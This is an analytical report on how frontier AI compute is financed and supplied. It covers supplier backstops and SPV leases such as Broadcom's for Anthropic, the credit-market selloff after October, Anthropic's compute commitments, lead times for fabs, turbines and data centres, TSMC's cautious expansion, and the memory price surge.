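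When lenders don't trust a customer enough, its supplier may give the customer credit, but more often it provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' loss if the customer stops paying. In August six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, said they were working together to lend $500 billion to Nvidia's customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) describes this as a sign that spending plans had outgrown what those customers could finance in the usual ways. A backstop is only as reliable as the supplier's own credit, and each new backstop uses up some of that credit.

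### How Anthropic financed chips it could not afford

The best-documented example of supplier support is the financing of Anthropic's data centres and chips, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, more than five times its annual revenue, which was then running at less than $9 billion. By August 2026 Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders had arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

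The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps to make. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never have much more money at risk than the equipment they could seize is worth.

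The debt comes in three tranches, which are layers with different rights to the SPV's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, then to holders of B. If the proceeds don't cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to $29 billion. Broadcom puts in no money at the start, but it would lose heavily if Anthropic failed and the chips had become hard to sell.

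Lenders asked for 2.75 percentage points more on B than on A2. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop, because A2 lenders are also repaid earlier. If lenders wanted one extra point just for being repaid last, for example, the backstop would be worth only 1.75 points. On $24 billion of debt, the backstop is therefore worth at most $660 million of interest a year.

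However, the bound applies only to the price of a fairly small loan. Without Broadcom, the SPV would have had to borrow all $34.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's promise and the chips. Some of the lenders who were willing to take $4.5 billion of that risk at 8.5% might have demanded a much higher rate to take about eight times as much, or refused. Broadcom may have helped mainly by increasing the amount that Anthropic could raise.

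Five project companies borrowed the other $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent on each one when it is ready, under an initial ten-year lease. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its backstop, which begins for each building only when that building's lease does. Until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work, which probably helps explain why they charged 7.75% on the $3.2 billion they lent, even with Google involved.

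Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading labs. If investors would lend this much to supply a company with $9 billion of revenue, they should lend more to supply a bigger one. Epoch also expects later deals to be larger and cheaper, because lenders will be able to see whether the first ones pay out. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2028, which would require nearly $700 billion at the price of the first deal.

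The study is limited because it covers one successful lab and shows what lenders thought in a good year for AI debt. Even then, there were doubts about the weaker borrowers. In early August, the price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, implied a roughly 50% chance of default within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*.

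### The selloff since October

CoreWeave was the first to lose investors' confidence in October. It leases data-centre space for 15 years or more and rents computing capacity to companies such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter periods. If those customers leave, CoreWeave still owes the rent. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that it had $72 billion of liabilities and that its implied chance of default rose above 60%. The same month, Oracle sent a legal notice seeking to defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico was late, and investors were confused about how much revenue OpenAI expected.

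CNA published Reuters's analysis of the damage on 2 December. It covers 110 AI-related bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033.

| Borrower | Rise in spread over three months (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 (median) |
| Major cloud companies, including Oracle | 18 (median) |
| Chipmakers | 30 (median) |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 61 |
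| All data-centre projects | 118 (median) |
| Oracle | 178 (median) |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 290 |
| CoreWeave, four unsecured bonds | 557 (median) |

Black Pearl and Helios have each borrowed against a data centre and will repay from rent, but the spread on Helios rose almost five times as much. The main difference between them is probably the tenant. Investors are also worried about delays. S&P downgraded the bonds of another project, Edged Compute, after late power lines pushed the opening of its Chicago facility into 2028.

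Borrowers can still choose to pay higher spreads, but a lender that has reached its limit may refuse to lend at any interest rate, which economists call credit rationing. Bloomberg found signs of this in November. A manager at a large European bank said the bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. Banks normally make room for new loans by selling old ones or paying others to take on the risk, but this could now take five months. Some insurers that share the risk had indicated months earlier that they were at or near their own limits.

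Other lenders objected to the contracts. One hedge fund turned down a data-centre deal because the customer could cancel if the project ran more than three months late. Lawyers had seen similar clauses that took effect after 180 days of delay. A data centre can take years to build, so a clause like this can leave lenders with a half-finished building and no tenant.

Some of the evidence is anonymous, but Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 people involved in financing data centres, and all of them said it had become much harder to raise money than a few months before. At least 18 data-centre financings in the junk-bond and loan markets had double-digit yields. Volta, a neocloud, had to offer more than 11% to find buyers for a $5 billion loan.

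### The deals that still went through

In the same weeks, lenders agreed to some of the largest AI financings so far. On 26 October Broadcom announced a second arrangement for Anthropic, worth $63 billion, for chips due from 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging about $43.5 billion in senior loans, and Blackstone is providing debt that ranks below them, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the deal "validates that there is capital available," as Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal* reports. Tan has an interest in saying this because Broadcom sells the chips, but the lenders' commitments support his claim.

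This backstop works slightly differently. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, so it pays $9 billion. The remaining $11 billion loss falls mostly on the junior lenders.

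Broadcom could owe about $43 billion under this agreement and up to $29 billion under the first, so its maximum liability for Anthropic is about $72 billion. Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it made several such promises in a short period. In December, Broadcom's bonds had a median spread of 123 basis points, the highest of the five chipmakers Reuters examined.

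Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also develops AI models, raised money without a supplier's backstop. Saturn Funding Trust, an SPV linked to Apollo, is borrowing most of the cost of about $47.3 billion worth of Nvidia chips and will lease them to SpaceX for about five years. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* calls the contract a "hell-or-high-water" lease, which means SpaceX has to keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete. The rent includes 5% of the financed cost, apparently each quarter, which would repay the full amount in five years. SpaceX also pays interest on the remaining balance.

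On 19 November the trust sold about $32 billion of bonds as part of a $43 billion package. The largest tranche, $25.2 billion, pays 8.259%, according to *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026). El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas* reports that this was 3.45 percentage points above the yield on Treasury bonds and about one point above the yield on SpaceX's own bonds. The extra point is surprising because Moody's had rated the trust's debt one step above SpaceX itself. Investors may have wanted compensation for an unfamiliar kind of bond. An analyst at CreditSights thought the sellers had set the yield high to attract traditional buyers, and the bonds did trade slightly above their issue price soon afterwards. Large investors had also committed more than $19 billion before the sale began.

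Saturn's 8.259% interest rate is much higher than the 5.75% on Broadcom's A2 tranche, partly because government bond yields rose and partly because Saturn's lenders depend on SpaceX alone. But this raises a chip user's payments by much less than the gap in rates suggests. If a company paid for $1 billion of chips in five equal instalments, one at the end of each year, it would pay about $252 million a year at 8.259% and $236 million at 5.75%, a difference of about 7%.

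| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $1 billion of chips | Increase over 5.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% (Broadcom's A2 tranche) | $236 million | – |
| 8.259% (Saturn's largest tranche) | $252 million | 7% |
| 17.5% (yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds) | $316 million | 34% |

Chips last only a few years, so most of each payment goes to repay their cost rather than to interest. This is also why high interest rates reduce investment in houses more than in chips. A lab that earns about two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute, as Anthropic did in the second quarter, can easily afford to pay 7% more for it. But a neocloud that charges customers a fixed price for compute might lose its whole profit if its costs rose by a third.

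Epoch AI was right that lenders would finance larger deals for frontier labs, since the second Broadcom deal was almost twice the size of the first. Epoch also expected these deals to become cheaper, which has not happened so far, at least for SpaceX.

### How one default could spread

Lenders can lend to several projects and still depend on one customer. If Anthropic stopped paying its bills, Fluidstack would lose its customer at five data centres, and Google would have to support the rent. Broadcom could owe tens of billions of dollars. SpaceX would lose a customer that has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute, and SpaceX's own lease payments support Saturn's bonds. Lake Mariner's debt, Broadcom's bonds and Saturn's bonds would probably all fall in value together, even though an investor who owned all three might think of them as separate risks.

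Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su tried to measure this effect in a working paper of November 2026, which Market Business News summarises. They mapped the industry's financial obligations as of mid-2026 and modelled an expansion in which debt paid for nearly 60% of the cost. Then they simulated what would happen if AI turned out to be much less productive than hoped. In one version, companies that lost revenue paid their own suppliers and lenders less, which spread the losses. When the researchers removed these spillovers among the key companies, private losses were roughly 30% lower.

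That is a substantial effect, but it also means most of the losses in the model would occur even if no company's troubles spread to another. The authors didn't estimate how likely the bad outcome is. They also found that existing projects have large equity cushions, so the owners would lose a lot of money before the lenders lost any. The cushions would shrink as the industry borrowed more.

Credit can also shrink before anyone defaults. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) argues that long-term contracts to buy compute work rather like credit. They raise the supplier's value, so it can borrow more and build more data centres. If investors begin to doubt that customers will honour the contracts, its value falls and it can borrow and build less. Something like this happened to CoreWeave in October, when its bonds crashed because investors doubted that big technology companies would need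 its data centres in future.

Backstops make each loan safer but leave more of the risk with a few guarantors. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, told Bloomberg that the problem might become finding investors willing to take on still more risk from "the same handful" of backstop providers. Banks are also exposed, because they lend to the private credit funds. However, a stress test published by Chicago Booth suggests this is not a repeat of the 2008–09 financial crisis.

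### Could the labs grow on revenue alone?

If lenders and shareholders stopped putting in more money, the labs would have to pay for new compute out of what they earn. The April 2025 essay *Finance and AI Timelines* predicted that this would happen and slow AI progress. It was a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which investment in data centres soars while revenue remains small.

The essay argued that investors saw OpenAI as the next Google or Facebook rather than as a bet on superintelligence. OpenAI was worth about four times as much as Anthropic, which seemed just as likely to build transformative AI but had far fewer consumers using its products. The essay predicted that investors would demand profits in the next recession or market slump, forcing the labs to move money and staff from research to products such as customer-service chatbots. Those products might eventually pay for the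 data centres needed for further progress, but this would take much longer than raising the money from investors.

One respondent objected that the labs were already doing most of what they could to raise revenue. The obvious way to increase profits was to cut research, but OpenAI's investors had shown little desire to make it do so. Another pointed out that Google had recently matched the best labs while making large profits from other products, so frontier research could continue at the technology giants if the start-ups ran out of money.

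Since then, revenue has grown much faster than the essay expected. Anthropic's rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year, according to one Reuters source. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, whereas the essay had assumed that an AI system good enough to do AI research would not make money until it achieved something extraordinary. Better coding models also help Anthropic's own researchers, so the company has faced less of a trade-off between products and research than the essay predicted.

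Anthropic has also kept spending on research. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its revenue was almost twice its total compute bill. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the same period was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and these rose in value as the company did.

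But revenue alone would not have paid for what Anthropic has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was running at $46 billion a year in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, while its growth fell from 144% to 47%. The essay was therefore right that a lab would grow more slowly if it had to earn the money before ordering the compute, even with revenue rising at a rate few companies have ever matched.

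### What Anthropic owes

By the time of its IPO, Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for data centres and chips. Infobae reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest runs until 2045. The total excludes another $125–150 billion of Google chips, which Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

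Anthropic can't avoid most of these payments by using less compute. A September draft of its prospectus, the document companies publish before selling shares, put the total at $518 billion or more. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay the difference. But from March, it can end its agreement with SpaceX by giving 90 days' notice.

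Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sales raised that to about $250 billion by adding $117.6 billion. If its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, it would take in another $289 billion, for a total of about $540 billion. After paying $447.5 billion for compute, it would have about $90 billion left for everything else. Its other operating costs were about $5 billion in the second quarter, which would come to $85 billion over 17 quarters at that rate.

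On these rough figures, Anthropic could just about pay its existing bills through 2030 without any growth or new loans. The calculation leaves out taxes, interest, share-sale fees and any rise in other costs. But it suggests that, as long as revenue didn't fall, a lending freeze in 2027 would not force Anthropic to give up the compute it has already ordered, and would mainly threaten its next round of orders.

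If Anthropic needs more money, it can draw on a $15 billion credit line from banks and borrow up to $77 billion from Broadcom, Google and Amazon by issuing notes that they can convert into shares. Broadcom would provide $42 billion of this, to cover lease payments. Its notes normally pay 9% interest, but they would become more expensive for Anthropic if it missed revenue conditions in the agreement. The rate would rise to 13%, and Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount to the market price.

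### Who is short of money?

The companies most clearly short of money are neoclouds and developers without a strong tenant or guarantor. Lenders treat even these companies differently depending on their collateral. CoreWeave plans to avoid new unsecured borrowing through 2027 if yields stay where they are, but it expects to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan, which is secured by Nvidia chips. That loan should cover more than 90% of the spending it is meant for, so CoreWeave can keep growing if it finds the rest elsewhere. A company planning a remote data centre without a customer would find it much harder to borrow.

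Oracle and SpaceX can still borrow, but lenders charge them much more than they charge other big technology companies. Spreads for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have hardly changed, so most of the increase in their borrowing costs comes from higher government bond yields.

Anthropic is in a better position than its lack of a credit rating might suggest. It has raised more from shareholders than any company before it, and its suppliers have strong reasons to keep it in business. It told investors in its draft prospectus that compute availability would be the main limit on its sales. When demand exceeded the capacity it had under contract, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term deals. A company short of money would probably have turned customers away.

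OpenAI may be more vulnerable. It has postponed its IPO until at least 2027, and investors are especially worried about the debts of two of its main partners, Oracle and SoftBank.

The weaker suppliers are the most exposed to a capital shortage, and their problems could leave the labs short of compute. Anthropic has promised $44.6 billion to Nscale and $41.3 billion to Lambda, both young infrastructure companies. Together these make up almost a tenth of its $895.4 billion in commitments. About $213.8 billion of that total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, completed facilities and regulatory approval. If a supplier couldn't borrow enough to build a data centre, Anthropic might owe it nothing, but would have to look elsewhere for the compute.

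For the next year or so, that would probably cause delays and higher prices rather than stop the leading labs from growing. S&P expects credit to remain available in 2027 but weaker borrowers to lose access sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). It also expects the six largest hyperscalers to invest more than $1.4 trillion that year, while bond sales worldwide grow by only 2.7%. If the hyperscalers' cash flow doesn't keep up with this spending, bond investors will have to put a much larger share of their money into AI. The labs would face a real shortage of capital if those investors refused and companies such as Broadcom and Google could no longer support other companies' debts.

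## How long do chips, fabs and power take to build?

A company with enough money can usually get more AI chips within a year, but mainly by outbidding someone else. Increasing the total supply takes longer. An ordinary data centre takes one or two years to build, a new fab takes three to five years to reach full production, and some large gas turbines now arrive more than five years after the order. Companies can do much of this work at the same time, so the wait for new compute depends on the slowest part.

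### From lithography machines to the grid

AI chips begin in a fab, where lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these machines take 12 to 18 months to deliver, and that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including installation and getting most of the chips to work.

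Building a new fab is slower. The main producer of AI chips is TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by Nvidia and others. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In July, he said the whole process takes five to seven years if TSMC also has to develop a new generation of chips (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

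TSMC spent $40.9 billion on capex in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In July it raised the plan to $60–64 billion, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that it kept that figure in October. It is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, lists one of these fabs opening in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and others in Tainan and Japan in 2028. By early 2025, customers had bought all of TSMC's Arizona output through 2027, Tom's Hardware reports.

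After a processor leaves the fab, it needs packaging, which joins it to its memory chips in a single unit. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method, because customers who could package chips elsewhere would buy more wafers from TSMC. Packaging capacity was still short in October, although TSMC expands it substantially every year.

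The finished chips go into servers, which need racks and cooling equipment. These seem to be less of a problem. Wei said in January that TSMC had looked into their supply and that everything was fine so far.

A data centre usually takes one or two years to build, but a very large one can take longer. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts. The developer Crusoe aimed to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. Developers can open the first halls of such sites while they build the rest.

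Power equipment has some of the longest waits. Large gas turbines take more than five years from order to delivery, and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021. Customers ordered 38 gigawatts of turbines in the second quarter of 2026 (Schick, *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy*, 2026). At that pace they would order about 150 gigawatts a year, more than twice the 60–70 gigawatts that the world's factories can make.

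Wood Mackenzie expected waits for gas turbines to start falling by 2027 as manufacturers expanded. Recent orders make that less likely. GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, plans to make 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, but expects to have sold its output through 2032 by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). It also makes transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for power lines and lower it for equipment. In February it completed its purchase of the transformer maker Prolec, but it doesn't expect investment in Prolec's factories to raise output substantially until 2028.

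A data centre that buys electricity from the grid doesn't need its own turbine, but it may have to queue for a connection. The utility first works out whether its lines, transformers and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, the data centre has to wait for upgrades, as Edged Compute's Chicago facility is doing. The length of the wait depends heavily on the site. wallstreetONLINE's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026) reports that grids and power stations in some US regions are reaching their limits, and that some places have halted new data centres.

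Grid planners have flagged 224 gigawatts of expected data-centre demand, more than twice the capacity of all the gas turbines ordered worldwide in 2025. Developers may never build some of that, because a developer can ask several utilities for power for one project. The extra requests still make the queue longer, since utilities have to study each one.

Companies disagree about which shortage matters most. In January the large cloud companies told Wei that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Companies that entered the business later had less time to plan theirs. Late deliveries have held up even Microsoft. TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

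### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would probably slow soon, partly because larger projects take longer. A lab can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but if it needs hundreds of thousands it has to wait for a data centre to be built and, beyond a certain scale, for new fabs.

| Main constraint | One lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
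|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises about 10,000-fold, or four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises by four to five years. This gives the estimate of roughly one extra year per tenfold increase.

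Epoch argues that long lead times slow growth because investors don't know how much compute they will want in five years. If they knew, they could order it now. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to fund a moderate expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next expansion. The longer the lead times, the longer they have to wait to see those earnings.

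Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. The value of that compute had been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and at that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected this to happen around 2035.

The following calculation roughly reproduces that result. Suppose OpenAI starts with $15 billion in mid-2025 and expands by a factor of 2.2 in each round. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes about four months longer than the one before, because 2.2 is about a third of the way to ten on a logarithmic scale.

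| Value of compute | If every round takes a year | If each round takes four months longer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

One trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, so the lead time grows by only 1.8 years. But the final date is delayed by four years, because each round has to wait for the one before it.

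Epoch gave several reasons to doubt its own forecast. The developer xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically took up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could pay to speed things up further, and robots or AI designers might eventually shorten construction. Better ways of predicting a model's economic value would also save time, because investors wouldn't need to wait for its sales.

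Epoch also thought each tenfold increase might add four months rather than a year. In the calculation above, this would bring the trillion-dollar date forward to early 2032. Even so, Epoch was confident that longer lead times would slow growth somewhat.

### What has happened since the forecast

It is too early to tell whether compute growth is slowing as predicted, because the two columns hardly differ before late 2027. So far, spending has not slowed. Anthropic's bills for data centres and chips in the twelve months after September are nearly four times its yearly rate of spending in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase may come from higher prices or prepayments, and suppliers may deliver late.

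Lead times have grown, as Epoch expected, and the wait for new fabs has started to matter sooner than its table implies. Epoch associated new fabs with a single lab investing $300 billion, but a fab serves many customers. The four largest hyperscalers alone will spend more than $600 billion in 2026, though not all of it on chips, so TSMC is already building the fabs described in the table's last row.

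The forecast has been less accurate about investors' behaviour. It assumed they would wait for the results of one expansion before funding the next, but AI companies have ordered several expansions at once. Anthropic, for example, arranged much of its $50 billion expansion before its revenue rose sharply, and it has since signed much larger contracts. If companies keep ordering ahead, the delays won't accumulate from one expansion to the next. Longer lead times would then postpone the trillion-dollar cluster by at most 1.8 years, to mid-2032.

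The selloff since October makes this less certain. Investors who refuse to finance a data centre without a strong tenant want evidence of demand before they pay, as Epoch expected. If lenders start to treat the leading labs the same way, the delays could accumulate after all.

### Why TSMC builds less than its customers want

TSMC could afford to build more fabs. In mid-2026 it had $110 billion in cash and securities and a gross margin of 67.7%, meaning that about two-thirds of its revenue was left after the direct costs of production. But it has to decide whether to build years before it knows how many chips customers will buy.

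Customers' forecasts are only a partial guide to demand. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was trying to tell him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." For example, if three cloud companies each expect to win half of a market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, which is lower than the sum of theirs. In January Wei admitted he was very nervous about whether AI demand was real, and said careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

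A fab depends heavily on high use to cover its fixed costs. TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on its first three fabs in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan, or about $22 billion each. Suppose the owner of one such fab spends the money evenly over three years of construction and wants a return of 10% a year. When the fab opens, the owner has about $25.5 billion to recover, including the return missed during construction. Recovering this over ten years of production, still with a 10% return, takes $4.1 billion a year. Staff, maintenance and other fixed costs add $1.4 billion a year, for a total of $5.5 billion.

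Suppose that at full capacity the fab sells $8 billion of chips a year and spends $1 billion on materials. That leaves $7 billion to cover the $5.5 billion of fixed costs, so the fab breaks even at 79% of capacity.

| Share of capacity in use | Sales minus materials | Gain or loss after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.0 billion | $1.5 billion gain |
| 79% | $5.5 billion | Break-even |
| 60% | $4.2 billion | $1.3 billion loss |
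| 50% | $3.5 billion | $2.0 billion loss |

With a required return of 10%, the fab would break even at 79%. If it could open as soon as the owner paid for it, it would break even at 71%. The break-even point would rise to 86% if the required return were 12%, or to 89% if chip prices fell by 10%. A higher cost of capital therefore discourages new fabs, but so does the fear of a fairly small fall in prices.

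These figures are illustrative, and TSMC currently has more room for error. A fab with the same costs and a gross margin of 66% would break even at about 44%. But a slump would also leave TSMC's existing plants partly idle while it had 20 new ones to pay for. An analyst at the broker eToro told AFP that if funding costs or anything else led the biggest buyers to slow their spending, chipmakers would quickly feel it (The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)).

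TSMC is planning cautiously. Its 2026 capex will be 47–56% higher than in 2025, while the four hyperscalers' spending rose 84% in the year to the third quarter. Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's 2027 capex is about $75 billion, although UBS expects $90 billion. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips was still far above supply in October. Wei nevertheless said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027, citing expensive components and the uncertain economy.

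TSMC also avoids sudden price increases. Wei says that a fourfold or fivefold rise would drive customers out of business, and he wants them to trust the company. This policy makes chips cheaper for the customers who get them, but TSMC earns less from a shortage than it could, so it has less reason to build fabs.

### Prepayments and long contracts

Buyers can encourage a supplier to expand by taking on some of its risk. In the example above, a customer could promise to pay for 80% of the fab's output, whether or not it needed the chips. The owner would then lose money only if the customer couldn't pay. If the customer also paid part of the price in advance, the owner would need less money of its own and would already hold some of the cash if the customer failed.

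GE Vernova has used both methods. The Japanese investment company SoftBank has ordered just under 8 gigawatts of gas equipment for a site in Ohio and has already paid more than half the price, although deliveries won't increase much until 2028 and 2029. Other customers pay to reserve production slots. GE Vernova says it needs no more capital to meet current demand, even though it is expanding its factories.

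This remedy works only for buyers who can raise money long before the equipment earns them anything. Nvidia's chief executive has said that a gigawatt of AI capacity could cost $50 billion. At that price, a company that paid 20% in advance would need $10 billion at the start, and waiting three years for delivery at 8% interest would cost it about $2.6 billion more. Alphabet could easily afford this, but many neoclouds could not. A shortage of financial capital can therefore prolong a physical shortage, because fewer buyers can give suppliers the guarantees they want.

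In a sponsored article published by The Information, executives of three neoclouds discussed the claim that capital rather than compute is the bottleneck. They have an interest in persuading investors to lend. But Charles Fisher of Lambda said the difficulty could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem," because customers appear much faster than data centres can be built. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said his company secures sites, finds customers and raises money at the same time.

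If AI companies lost access to funding in 2027, suppliers would probably finish the fabs and turbines already well under way, but they would start fewer new ones. Some of the resulting shortage might not appear until around 2030, and by then investors could be eager to lend again.

### The memory shortage

Memory suppliers have expanded too little and let the price rise. The main kind of memory is DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. AI processors use large amounts of a faster version called high-bandwidth memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved production towards high-bandwidth and server memory, which earn them more than memory for phones and computers, according to The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs*.

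Memory chip manufacturers had little spare capacity because they had sharply cut spending on new plants after the last price collapse cost them tens of billions of dollars. The consultant William Keating says in Dawn's *Memory chip crunch set to drive up smartphone prices* (2025) that they deliberately limited capacity to keep prices high. When AI demand turned out much stronger than expected, they could not increase output quickly. Eastern Eye's *Smartphones and PCs may get up to 20 per cent more expensive* reports that by January, Samsung and SK Hynix, which together control more than 70% of the market, had no capacity left to sell for 2026.

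The price of one type of DRAM rose 75% between December 2025 and January 2026 (Wu, Mochizuki and Lee, 2026, *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels deepening supply crunch for chips*). In the third quarter of 2026, global DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, but shipments had grown by only about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*), so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

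At the previous year's prices, the memory sold that quarter would have cost about $44 billion, so buyers paid roughly $155 billion extra. Phone and computer makers paid part of this, so it isn't all AI spending. For comparison, the four largest hyperscalers' total capex that quarter was about $210 billion. Some of the growth in AI spending has evidently gone to higher memory prices instead of more compute.

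High prices give manufacturers a strong reason to expand, and Samsung announced a new plant in South Korea in November 2025. But new plants take years to build and equip, and manufacturers also have to consider that extra supply could lower the price of everything else they sell. If the industry increased output by 10% and the price fell by 20%, its revenue would drop by 12%. This risk is serious because buyers paid 4.5 times as much for nearly the same quantity, so a modest surplus could bring the price down just as sharply.

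Forecasts of when the shortage will end keep moving later. In November 2025, one fund manager expected higher prices through at least early 2026. By January, the research firm IDC thought the shortage could last until at least 2027. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reported in November 2026 that prices would probably keep rising through 2027.

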